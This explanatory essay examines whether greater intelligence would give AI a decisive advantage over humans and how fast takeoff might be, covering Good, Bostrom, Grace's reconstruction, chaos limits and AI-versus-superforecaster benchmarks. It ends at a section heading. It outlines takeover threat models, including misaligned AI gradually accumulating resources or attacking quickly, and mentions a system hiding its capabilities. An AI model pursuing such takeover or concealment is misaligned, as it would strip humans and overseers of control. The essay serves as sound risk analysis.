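# How much advantage greater intelligence gives, and whether the speed of AI takeoff can be predicted

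## The two premises and what they mean

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, or leave people permanently without control of their future, tend to rest on two premises. The advantage premise is that a system more intelligent than humans would have a large advantage over them, perhaps so large that resistance would be pointless. The speed premise is that AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it very quickly, perhaps before anyone could respond. Risk proponents (people who make these arguments) often state the two premises together, and critics often reject them together. But they are separate claims, because how much extra intelligence helps whoever has it is a different question from how long it takes to develop.

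Both premises concern machines that nobody has built yet, although AI has moved closer to them. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's vocabulary

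The speed premise goes back to Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

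Good showed that a machine far more intelligent than any person could improve on itself, but he did not say how quickly. Each improvement might take a week or twenty years, and the improvements might shrink until they stopped mattering. His argument also does not cover how AI would reach that level in the first place, which is the subject of much of the present disagreement.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary that most of the debate now uses. His short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) described superintelligence as a general intelligence far better than the ablest people in every area of thought that matters. The definition in his 2014 book of the same name, which Wikipedia quotes, relaxes "every" to "virtually all". The term now usually means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Bostrom counts creativity, social intuition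 and wisdom as parts of intelligence, so a machine that won every mathematics contest but could not tell when a negotiator was bluffing would not qualify. He thought machines could become superintelligent partly because an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, and a copy of an artificial mind starts with everything its predecessors knew. He thought better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory, but are harder to predict.

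His other lasting term is decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Gaining this advantage also takes more than the ability to cause a catastrophe, because an AI could destroy both humanity and itself without ever dominating others.

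Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a stricter test. An actor has the advantage if it could, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. For some years after 1945, only the United States had atomic weapons and practical means of delivering them, and some senior officers wanted a preventive war while this lasted. The idea never got further than a strategy exercise, and Eisenhower later recoiled from the death toll that such a war would bring. Even if the United States had the military capability, it is doubtful that it ever had a decisive strategic advantage on Pimpale's test, because it was probably unwilling to use that capability.

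Just as what a weapon can do differs from what its owner can get with it, an AI system's capability differs from its power. Capability is what the system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is its ability to change the world as it chooses. A system could design an excellent weapon and still need energy, materials, physical experiments and an army able to use it. Pimpale lists these needs among the standard objections to easy world domination. Rivals could also retaliate or steal the design. In a comment under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that if AI made one firm economically dominant, other people would be more likely to confiscate its assets by force than to let it take the world's resources. Even a mediocre program could have considerable power, however, if someone connected it to a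 nuclear arsenal.

The advantage premise contains two claims. The first is that greater intelligence yields much greater capability, and the second is that much greater capability yields power over people who don't want to lose their own. Evidence for the first claim is not necessarily evidence for the second.

### Two routes to losing control

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, wrote the clearest outline of where these premises do their work, and she wrote it in order to pick holes in it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reconstructs the argument in three steps ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

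1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, that is, to push towards some outcome.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe, because good goals are hard to find and hard to instil.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems would be able to take control of it from humans.

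The two premises belong to the third step. Grace offers two routes through it, and the argument needs only one of them to work.

On the quick route, superhuman AI rapidly destroys humanity. It might already be good enough at designing technology and at strategic scheming to do this, or become good enough through an intelligence explosion. Grace adds that this could happen at exceptionally high levels of intelligence, or at levels only mildly above our own if highly destructive ideas can be found there. On the gradual route, AI systems accumulate power and resources year after year, with no real attack, until they control what happens. Their far greater intelligence makes power and resources easier for them to get than for humans.

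Both routes need the advantage premise, but the quick route needs a stronger version of it. In the quick route, AI must beat humanity outright in a contest that people resist, or would resist if they noticed in time. The gradual route needs a much smaller advantage. Suppose, as a toy case, that misaligned AI systems hold 1% of the world's resources and that their holdings grow by 5% a year while everyone else's grow by 2%. They reach half the total in about 160 years. If their holdings grow by 20% a year instead, they reach half in about 28 years. This route requires that the edge persist and that, for all those years, nobody taxes it away, switches the systems off, or owns them and keeps the proceeds.

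The speed premise is less central than people tend to think. The gradual route doesn't need it, and the quick route needs it only in the version where an intelligence explosion supplies the dangerous abilities. A quick attack is different from a quick takeoff, though people often confuse the two. AI that took thirty years to go from human level to superintelligence might then be able to kill everyone in a week.

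Speed does affect how much people can do beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* contrasts gradual and sudden change. If change is gradual, people can see it coming, test systems slightly below human level, and bring governments on board, but no single actor can control the outcome. If it is sudden, the methods for making AI safe have to be ready in advance, without trial and error on the real system, and whoever has the first such system has complete control over what follows.

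### What counts as a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long the transition takes. Bostrom's book calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), he thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one. Many writers now call a takeoff of a few years "slow", though Bostrom would have called it moderate, so people who expect the same number of years can appear to disagree.

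The endpoints of a takeoff are also hard to define, so Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, suggests looking at physical technology instead. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the fast view, software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months, and technology that would have taken humans centuries follows within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI still improves AI, but that improvement depends on chip factories and other physical plant, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics about AI risk expect no takeoff at all, with AI speeding research up modestly or only keeping it from slowing down.

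People also confuse the speed of a takeoff with its smoothness. To separate the two, *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, which appears as a sudden step in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. A takeoff can be very fast without any such step if a single accelerating trend gets steep. Guns, for example, improved continuously. Early ones were worse than crossbows, and a long series of modest inventions led to the rifle, at a pace that picked up sharply during the industrial revolution. The atomic bomb was a discontinuity because a fission chain reaction does not run at all until every part is in place.

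Applied to AI, the continuous view is that before any system speeds up AI research enormously, some earlier system will speed it up a little. The discontinuous view requires a threshold above which self-improvement keeps going and below which it dies out. Good's argument does not establish that such a threshold exists. A continuous, or "slow", takeoff does not imply a long wait for human-level AI. If the research is equally hard either way, the continuous path gets there sooner, because the weaker systems along the way help to build the stronger ones.

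In 2018, Christiano proposed a test for slow takeoff that doesn't require measuring intelligence. In the version given in AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even in a "slow" takeoff the world economy would grow several times faster than it does today.

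A slow takeoff can look faster still, as a simple calculation in the forum exchange *a slow takeoff might still look fast* shows. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI produced 1/81 of what humans did, a little over 1%. Over those four years the total therefore rose from just above one unit to two, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to make that a full doubling. The takeoff counts as slow because this four-year doubling finished before the one-year doubling began, even though AI went from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years. If AI output grew much faster than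 threefold a year, the takeoff would count as fast.

One weakness of the test is that it tracks output, which can lag behind capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano's main opponent on this question, notes that regulators may keep capable systems off the market and that a system with bad goals may have reason to hide what it can do. Growth figures might therefore look unremarkable until the catastrophe he fears.

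### Why the two questions are independent

How much advantage superintelligence would have and how quickly it would arrive are questions with separate answers, and all four combinations make sense.

- A large advantage with a fast takeoff is Bostrom's scenario of a "seed AI", which rewrites itself into something radically superintelligent within weeks or hours and can then develop weapons and self-replicating machines.
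- A large advantage with a slow takeoff would look like Grace's gradual route stretched over decades. Rival systems exist at every stage and nothing ever jumps, but by the end people cannot keep hold of anything the machines want.
- A small advantage with a fast takeoff is possible if thinking is not the scarce ingredient. AI might outclass every scientist within months and then wait, like everyone else, for clinical trials and construction crews. The writer Kevin Kelly has objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion on roughly these grounds.
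- A small advantage with a slow takeoff is close to what Cotra's sceptics expect, with AI helping the richest economies to go on growing at 2% a year for a while longer.

The answers can still influence each other. If extra intelligence helps a lot with AI research in particular, takeoff will tend to be faster. The speed of takeoff then affects how far the leading project gets ahead of the others. In Cotra's example, a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology, which would probably be decisive. Pimpale notes that when takeoff is slow, several projects may be taking off at once, with none far ahead of the rest. Christiano took a similar view in 2014. He thought very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. But this concerns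 the lead of one AI project over another, and several evenly matched superintelligences could all be far ahead of humans.

The people who argue most about these questions disagree widely. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold the advantage premise in its strongest form, and argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that failing to control superintelligence could mean the death of every person on Earth. Christiano expects AI to transform the world before it reaches the levels Yudkowsky worries about, though according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Tom Davidson builds quantitative models of takeoff that track software, hardware and economic output. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten.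 Grace takes the risk argument seriously and has mapped its gaps, and has said that she does not think Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff holds. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), expects something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventors building on each other's work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's effects to spread over decades, and think that people can limit how much power AI systems get even as their capabilities grow.

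## How much room there is above human ability

Extra intelligence can help with a task only if there is room to improve. This headroom is the gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, and it varies greatly between tasks. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives three games as examples. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom, because people already play it perfectly and can always force a draw. Chess has plenty, and the best computer has been better than the best human since 1997. Pinball has little, because nobody, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will go after a few bounces.

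The advantage premise holds only if the tasks that give people power over each other are more like chess than like the other two.

### The physical case for a lot of headroom

Human brains have limits that are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. Kaj Sotala lists several in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Brain cells use a lot of energy, signals travel slowly along neurons, and the ion channels that produce those signals are unreliable. As a brain gets bigger, wiring also takes up a growing share of it. It would be a strange coincidence if extra intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level these limits allow.

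People also can't keep much in mind at once. Sotala cites an estimate by the psychologist Gary Klein that human mental simulations involve about three causal factors and six steps, whereas ordinary computer models can have tens of thousands of variables. But adding memory chips to a simulated brain wouldn't let it think about more things at a time unless it also had algorithms that could use the extra memory. Some psychologists suspect that people with better working memory are mainly better at ignoring what is irrelevant, which would mean that working memory depends more on software than on storage.

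Copying is a simpler advantage. Training one surgeon takes decades, but once a company has trained an AI system, it can run as many copies as its hardware allows. The copies don't sleep, and they can pass on what they learn. A thousand copies are probably worth less than a thousand different experts, since they all have the same blind spots, but they are worth far more than one.

### Thinking 10,000 times faster

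The best-known number in the physical case is about speed. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second. That is a ratio of ten million. Suppose it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. The machine is then still faster by a factor of

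10⁹ ÷ (10² × 10³) = 10⁴, or 10,000.

At that speed, a year's thinking takes about 53 minutes. If a colleague takes a minute to answer a question, the machine has time for a week's thinking while it waits.

The thousand operations are steps that must happen one after another. Steps that can run in parallel don't slow the machine down if it has enough hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hundreds of transistors recording the strength of a spike, which changes a thousand times in a row as the spike travels, and they consider this a generous allowance. They present the result as a claim about what physics permits, and they don't claim to know how many transistors it would take to simulate a real neuron.

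They leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows how many sequential steps that takes, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took well over a thousand. If it took a hundred thousand, the advantage would shrink to a factor of a hundred.

A more serious omission is the amount of hardware. The AI researcher Ege Erdil had already criticised this kind of comparison in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). Erdil points out that the chips that run AI tick about once a nanosecond but don't complete any useful computation in one tick. Erdil prefers to compare total arithmetic, and uses a figure of 10¹⁵ operations per second for one human brain, which is roughly what one leading AI chip of the early 2020s could do. On those numbers, running a human-like mind at 10,000 times human speed takes 10,000 chips, which also have to exchange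 data fast enough to keep up. The same chips could instead run 10,000 minds at ordinary speed.

The brain figure is very uncertain. AI Impacts collected estimates from 10¹¹ to 10⁴³ operations per second, the highest of which counts the random motion of individual molecules. In an informal poll of neuroscientists, most put it between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵. At 10¹⁸, the sped-up mind would need ten million chips. So Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that thought could run much faster than it does in humans, but they don't show that this would take little hardware. The estimate also doesn't cover the quality of the thinking. Someone who had never heard of calculus might or might not invent it in a thousand years.

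### Which tasks have room

How much these advantages are worth depends on the task. Grace guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but she doesn't think this is obvious, and she describes three kinds of task that have little:

- People know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it. Tic-tac-toe is one case, and getting the energy out of fuel is another.
- People already have most of the value. Most of what is good about a fork is that it has a handle with prongs on the end. If forks are 95% as good as they can be, a machine might find the remaining improvements much faster than human designers do, but it will never make a fork that is twice as good.
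- The task quickly becomes intractable. For some mathematical problems, the work needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no method does well across the board. Weather forecasting runs into a similar barrier.

Grace expects much more room above human ability where people use clumsy methods. Before anyone built a calculator, it was perhaps predictable that machines would be faster at arithmetic, because people can only hold a few digits in their heads and that doesn't seem like an intrinsically hard problem. As another example, Grace notices that when she thinks about macroeconomics, she basically uses her intuitions about water. There may also be a lot of room in games like chess, if perfect play is far better than anything anyone has seen, and in work where thinking takes up the time and finishing twice as fast is twice as good.

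Contests matter most for the advantage premise and are the hardest category to classify. It always helps to be a bit better than the opponent, so the returns to skill don't run out. But if both sides improve, neither gains anything. Grace imagines that verdicts would come out much as before if superhuman prosecutors faced superhuman defence lawyers, and that much better advertisements would soon meet much better resistance to advertising. So a lot of headroom in a contest gives AI an advantage over people only if people don't have comparable AI on their side.

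### Chaos as a ceiling

Weather and pinball are hard for a reason that more intelligence can't fix. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew every force in nature and the position of everything, and could therefore calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, answer him with chaos theory. Even if the world follows exact laws, nobody can measure its present state exactly, and in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially. If the error starts at δ₀, then after time t it is about

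δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, says how fast errors grow. A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that is too big to tolerate. Solving for that moment gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

Because of the logarithm, large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only a little. Suppose errors in some system double every two days. A thousand is about 2¹⁰, so measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays the forecast's failure by ten doublings, or twenty days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another twenty days. Thinking harder about the same measurements can remove calculation errors, but it can't recover digits that nobody measured. Ganguly (2025) treats this horizon as a strict bound on any algorithmic intelligence.

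Heninger works through a cleaner example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at least L = 5 cm apart on a flat, frictionless table, and the aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit its curved surface at points where the tilt differs by an angle of at least d/R. They bounce off in directions that differ by twice that angle, so by the time they reach the next disc they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, or 5d with these measurements.

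So each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disc, so the ball might miss the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after four bounces, so making the placement a million times more precise adds only eight bounces.

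Real weather may be even harder to predict than the formula suggests. Heninger and Johnson put the useful limit of detailed forecasts at about ten days, after which historical averages do better. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that in weather simulations, tiny disturbances grow in storm clouds and reach the largest planetary scales after about two weeks. The physicist Tim Palmer argues in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024) that the horizon for fluids is probably fixed, however small the initial error. This can happen if smaller errors grow faster. For example, if the first thousandfold improvement in measurement adds twenty days, the next adds ten, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, then no number of improvements will add more than forty days in total.

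AI forecasting doesn't get around this. Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, reporting on an earlier study by Selz and Craig, says that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect. If small errors stay small in such a model, the model is flawed, and the lack of error growth is no reason to trust its forecast for next month.

People may be partly chaotic too. AI Impacts reports that chaos in groups of neurons typically sets in within less than a second. Even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in any behaviour that depends on this chaos. An AI system therefore couldn't rehearse a conversation on a simulated person, choose the sentence that worked, and count on the real person reacting the same way. This rules out one kind of takeover story, in which an AI confined to a computer makes someone use a slightly different tone of voice and so starts a chain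 of events that leads to the construction of nanofactories.

It is a much weaker reason to think people are hard to manipulate. Much of human behaviour is predictable anyway, and con artists manipulate people without simulating their brains. AI Impacts suggests checking how well brainwashing by humans works, but says it hasn't yet done so.

Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, think long-range planning generally has a low ceiling. They say detailed prediction works for short-term goals, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb, so a chief executive with AI advisers might be able to compete with a superintelligence. Their evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts accepts that chaos lowers the return on each extra bit of intelligence,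 but argues that finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and that the Swedish data would look the same if charisma mattered more for mayors than for doctors. It concludes that a superintelligence's advantage may be smaller than people expect, but sees no sign that it is close to zero.

### Why a ceiling may not help

Sotala replies that a limit on prediction doesn't show that humans are anywhere near it. Yudkowsky and Soares make much the same point about limits in general in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, where they agree that AI will meet bottlenecks and plateaus but see no reason why these should come close to the human range.

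There is some evidence that the returns to ability don't flatten out at the top of the human range. Sotala points to the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in predicting world events. Its best participants, called superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, so chaos clearly wasn't what limited the others' accuracy. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed over 5,000 exceptionally able people. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned patents, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. Among people selected as the top one in ten thousand, 19% had earned patents. High scores also bring opportunities, which may explain part of the difference.

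However, the same material also shows signs of a ceiling. Sotala notes that the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts falls towards chance at three to five years. This could be because the forecasters aren't good enough or because the events can't be predicted that far ahead, and the tournament can't show which. Weather is a case where the forecasters were the limit, since people could only guess at tomorrow's weather until meteorologists found the regularities that make it possible to forecast.

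*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if an unpredictable world made good planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either. To conclude from chaos that AI can't do much better than humans, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable structure there is, without also ruling out future human progress, and nobody has shown this.

Another reply is that you can get what you want without predicting everything. Heninger himself notes that professional pinball players don't try to follow the ball through the chaotic part of the table. They catch it on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to them. A commenter on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* responds that control usually works this way. Another, under *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, describes intelligence as pushing the world towards intended outcomes,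 with prediction as only one part of that.

Steering a chaotic system can be much easier than predicting it. By Heninger's own numbers, a player needs atomic precision to predict 12 bounces from a single measurement. But if the player can correct the ball's course to within 2 mm of the intended path after every bounce, the ball reaches the next disc only about 1 cm off, and the player can keep correcting it indefinitely. Engineers can similarly hold a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, upright by vibrating it rapidly. Sotala expects a superintelligence to work this way. He agrees that no mind could write one master plan for conquering the world, but a strong chess player doesn't work out the whole game before the first move either.

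Steering requires access. The player in this example has to be able to touch the ball faster than the errors grow. AI Impacts makes this point about people, who might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. If the relevant chaos in a brain takes less than a second, then precise control would seem to need inputs at least that often, which is too frequent for email. Coarser influence needs much less. In a conflict, other people are also pushing the ball. The steering reply is therefore a good answer to the idea that chaos protects humanity, but it makes the outcome depend on who can act on the world, which is more a question of power than of intelligence.

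### What thinking cannot replace

Some facts cannot be learned from the data anyone has. If two theories agree about every observation made so far, a brilliant scientist may be able to say which is more elegant and design an experiment to distinguish them, but someone still has to run the experiment.

Greater intelligence could reduce the number of patients a drug trial needs, but not necessarily the time it takes. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug and 52% recover with it. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs nearly 10,000 people in each group to detect the difference. If a better drug raises recovery to 70%, about 90 in each group is enough. A superintelligence that could pick the better drug would therefore need far fewer patients and much less money to test it. But if recovery means being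 alive in five years, both trials take five years. A superintelligence thinking at 10,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of human thinking time while it waited for the result.

If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a project and physical work the rest, infinitely fast thought makes the project at most ten times faster. AI research faces a similar limit because its experiments need computing time. Grace suggests that if there is limited room above human ability, AI might bring a brief golden age of science, after which progress would be very fast only where thinking was the main bottleneck. She names medicine as a field where it isn't.

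The computer scientist Bill Hibbard has argued that because knowledge comes from interacting with the world, AI would have to learn slowly. Sotala thinks this overstates how much interaction is needed. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing live opponents. They guess the grandmaster's next move and then look it up, which gives them feedback without a match. A machine can do this with thousands of games at once. It can also learn by playing against itself, which works in chess and Go because a computer can simulate the rules perfectly. It can't simulate people that well, but it can test its guesses about them against the large record of human conversation online. A better learner would also need fewer examples.

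Sotala expects AI to be able to master mathematics and software security largely without new contact with the outside world, and AI's results in mathematics have since supported this. He thinks physics would probably need new experiments. But a system seeking power wouldn't have to master every field, and the ones it could learn fastest might be enough. The protection people get from the need for experiments therefore depends on what a takeover would require. Breaking into computers takes little besides thinking and a network connection, while a new weapon usually has to be built and tested, with some failures, before it works.

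## What contests between AI and skilled humans show

Having AI compete against skilled people is a more direct way to learn how close they already are to the best possible performance than reasoning from physics or chaos theory, which cannot settle the question. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest.

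Forecasting and persuasion both matter for the advantage premise, because a system that could predict events much further ahead than any government, or persuade anyone to do anything, would find it much easier to take power than one that could only prove theorems.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI can far outperform people, as it did in chess, in relatively few real-world tasks. Many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can remove because the events themselves are partly random, and they think humans already make little more than this minimum error.

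Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that people evolved on the African savannah, where nobody needed to give precise probabilities for elections, so it would be odd if they had ended up with the best possible ability to do it. And if human intelligence kept evolving after the invention of farming, as some evidence suggests, it can't have reached its maximum on the savannah.

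In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they don't think biology sets the limit on what people can do. People's abilities depend on their tools, training and data, and improve as those improve, which is why someone from the savannah couldn't predict a modern election. The irreducible error can change too, since better polls make elections easier to forecast. They claim that huge amounts of computation don't give a decisive edge in forecasting, as they do in chess, so a trained team with fairly simple tools can get almost all the achievable accuracy.

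This is a good answer to the evolutionary argument, but it makes the prediction harder to test, because they count AI among the tools that people master. A team that can consult the best AI can always submit the AI's own forecast, so AI alone could hardly beat the team by much. The original wording, with "simple automated tools", gives a fairer test.

### The Brier score

Most forecasting contests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

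The score also makes the idea of irreducible error precise. Let q be the best probability anyone could give on the available evidence. A forecaster who says p can expect to score

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's mistake. If q is 70%, a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21, and someone who says 60% expects 0.22. Greater intelligence could improve the second forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01.

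Nobody can observe q for a one-off event such as an election, so a forecaster's average score doesn't show how much of it was avoidable. But if AI reliably scored much better than the best people on the same questions, those people can't have been near the best possible score.

### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which continually compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, many of them about one-off events. The rest are "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as economic statistics and share prices. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows the outcomes when the models make their forecasts, so the models can't have learned the answers in training.

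At the start of 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The best AI score had improved from 0.117 to 0.102 over the previous year, so the gap equaled about a year of progress. They extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range of January 2026 to November 2027.

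Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The p-value for Cassi, the top entrant, was 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute thought the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

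ForecastBench now publishes an index on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The superforecasters' score is much better than guessing but far from perfect. A forecaster would get it by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and a 31.1% chance to every event that didn't.

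The main objection is that the human scores are old. Thirty-nine superforecasters each forecast once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. ForecastBench adjusts for how difficult the questions are. On market questions, it subtracts the score the market price would have received, so forecasters earn credit only for beating the market. The institute concedes that such comparisons get less reliable over time.

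Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, pointed out in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally make and update forecasts in teams, and teams do better. However, the human score is the median of a whole group's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than most of the group's members. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* thought it unfair to compare that median with a single AI model.

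A deeper problem is that high scores on the market questions may not show forecasting skill, because forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecast is due and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reanalysed 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than this price. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench's own models scored 51.5 on the index without the price, barely better than always saying 50%. They scored 68.1 with the price, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it unchanged.

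On these questions, both forecasters in the July comparison started from the crowd's opinion and perhaps improved on it slightly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well AI forecasts without a crowd's opinion to start from.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October, Harford wrote that the institute had not finished collecting human forecasts, so the parity claim still depends on a comparison with the human forecasters from 2024.

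### FutureEval

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a contest, FutureEval, that avoids the worst of these problems. Ten professional forecasters, picked for their track records, answer the same questions as the AI systems, or "bots", over the same period. The professionals get three days per question and can read and discuss each other's forecasts, which the bots can't see. The opposing team consists of ten bots chosen for their results on a separate set of questions. Good Judgment has praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark up to date.

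According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals, respectively, gave to the actual outcome. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026) covers the latest season in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically clear win for the professionals |
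|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

If the professionals gave a 60% probability to an event that then happened, a score of −20 would mean that the bots gave it about 49%, and a score of −0.26 would mean that they gave it 59.8%. The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was nowhere near statistically significant (p = 0.935), so the teams were effectively tied.

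As individuals, the professionals still look better. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot. In summer only four did, though professionals still took six of the top ten places. Individual rankings depend heavily on luck, so the team comparison is more reliable.

Results in other contests were similar. In the spring Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, people took the first two places and a bot came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

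### A ceiling or a point on a rising line

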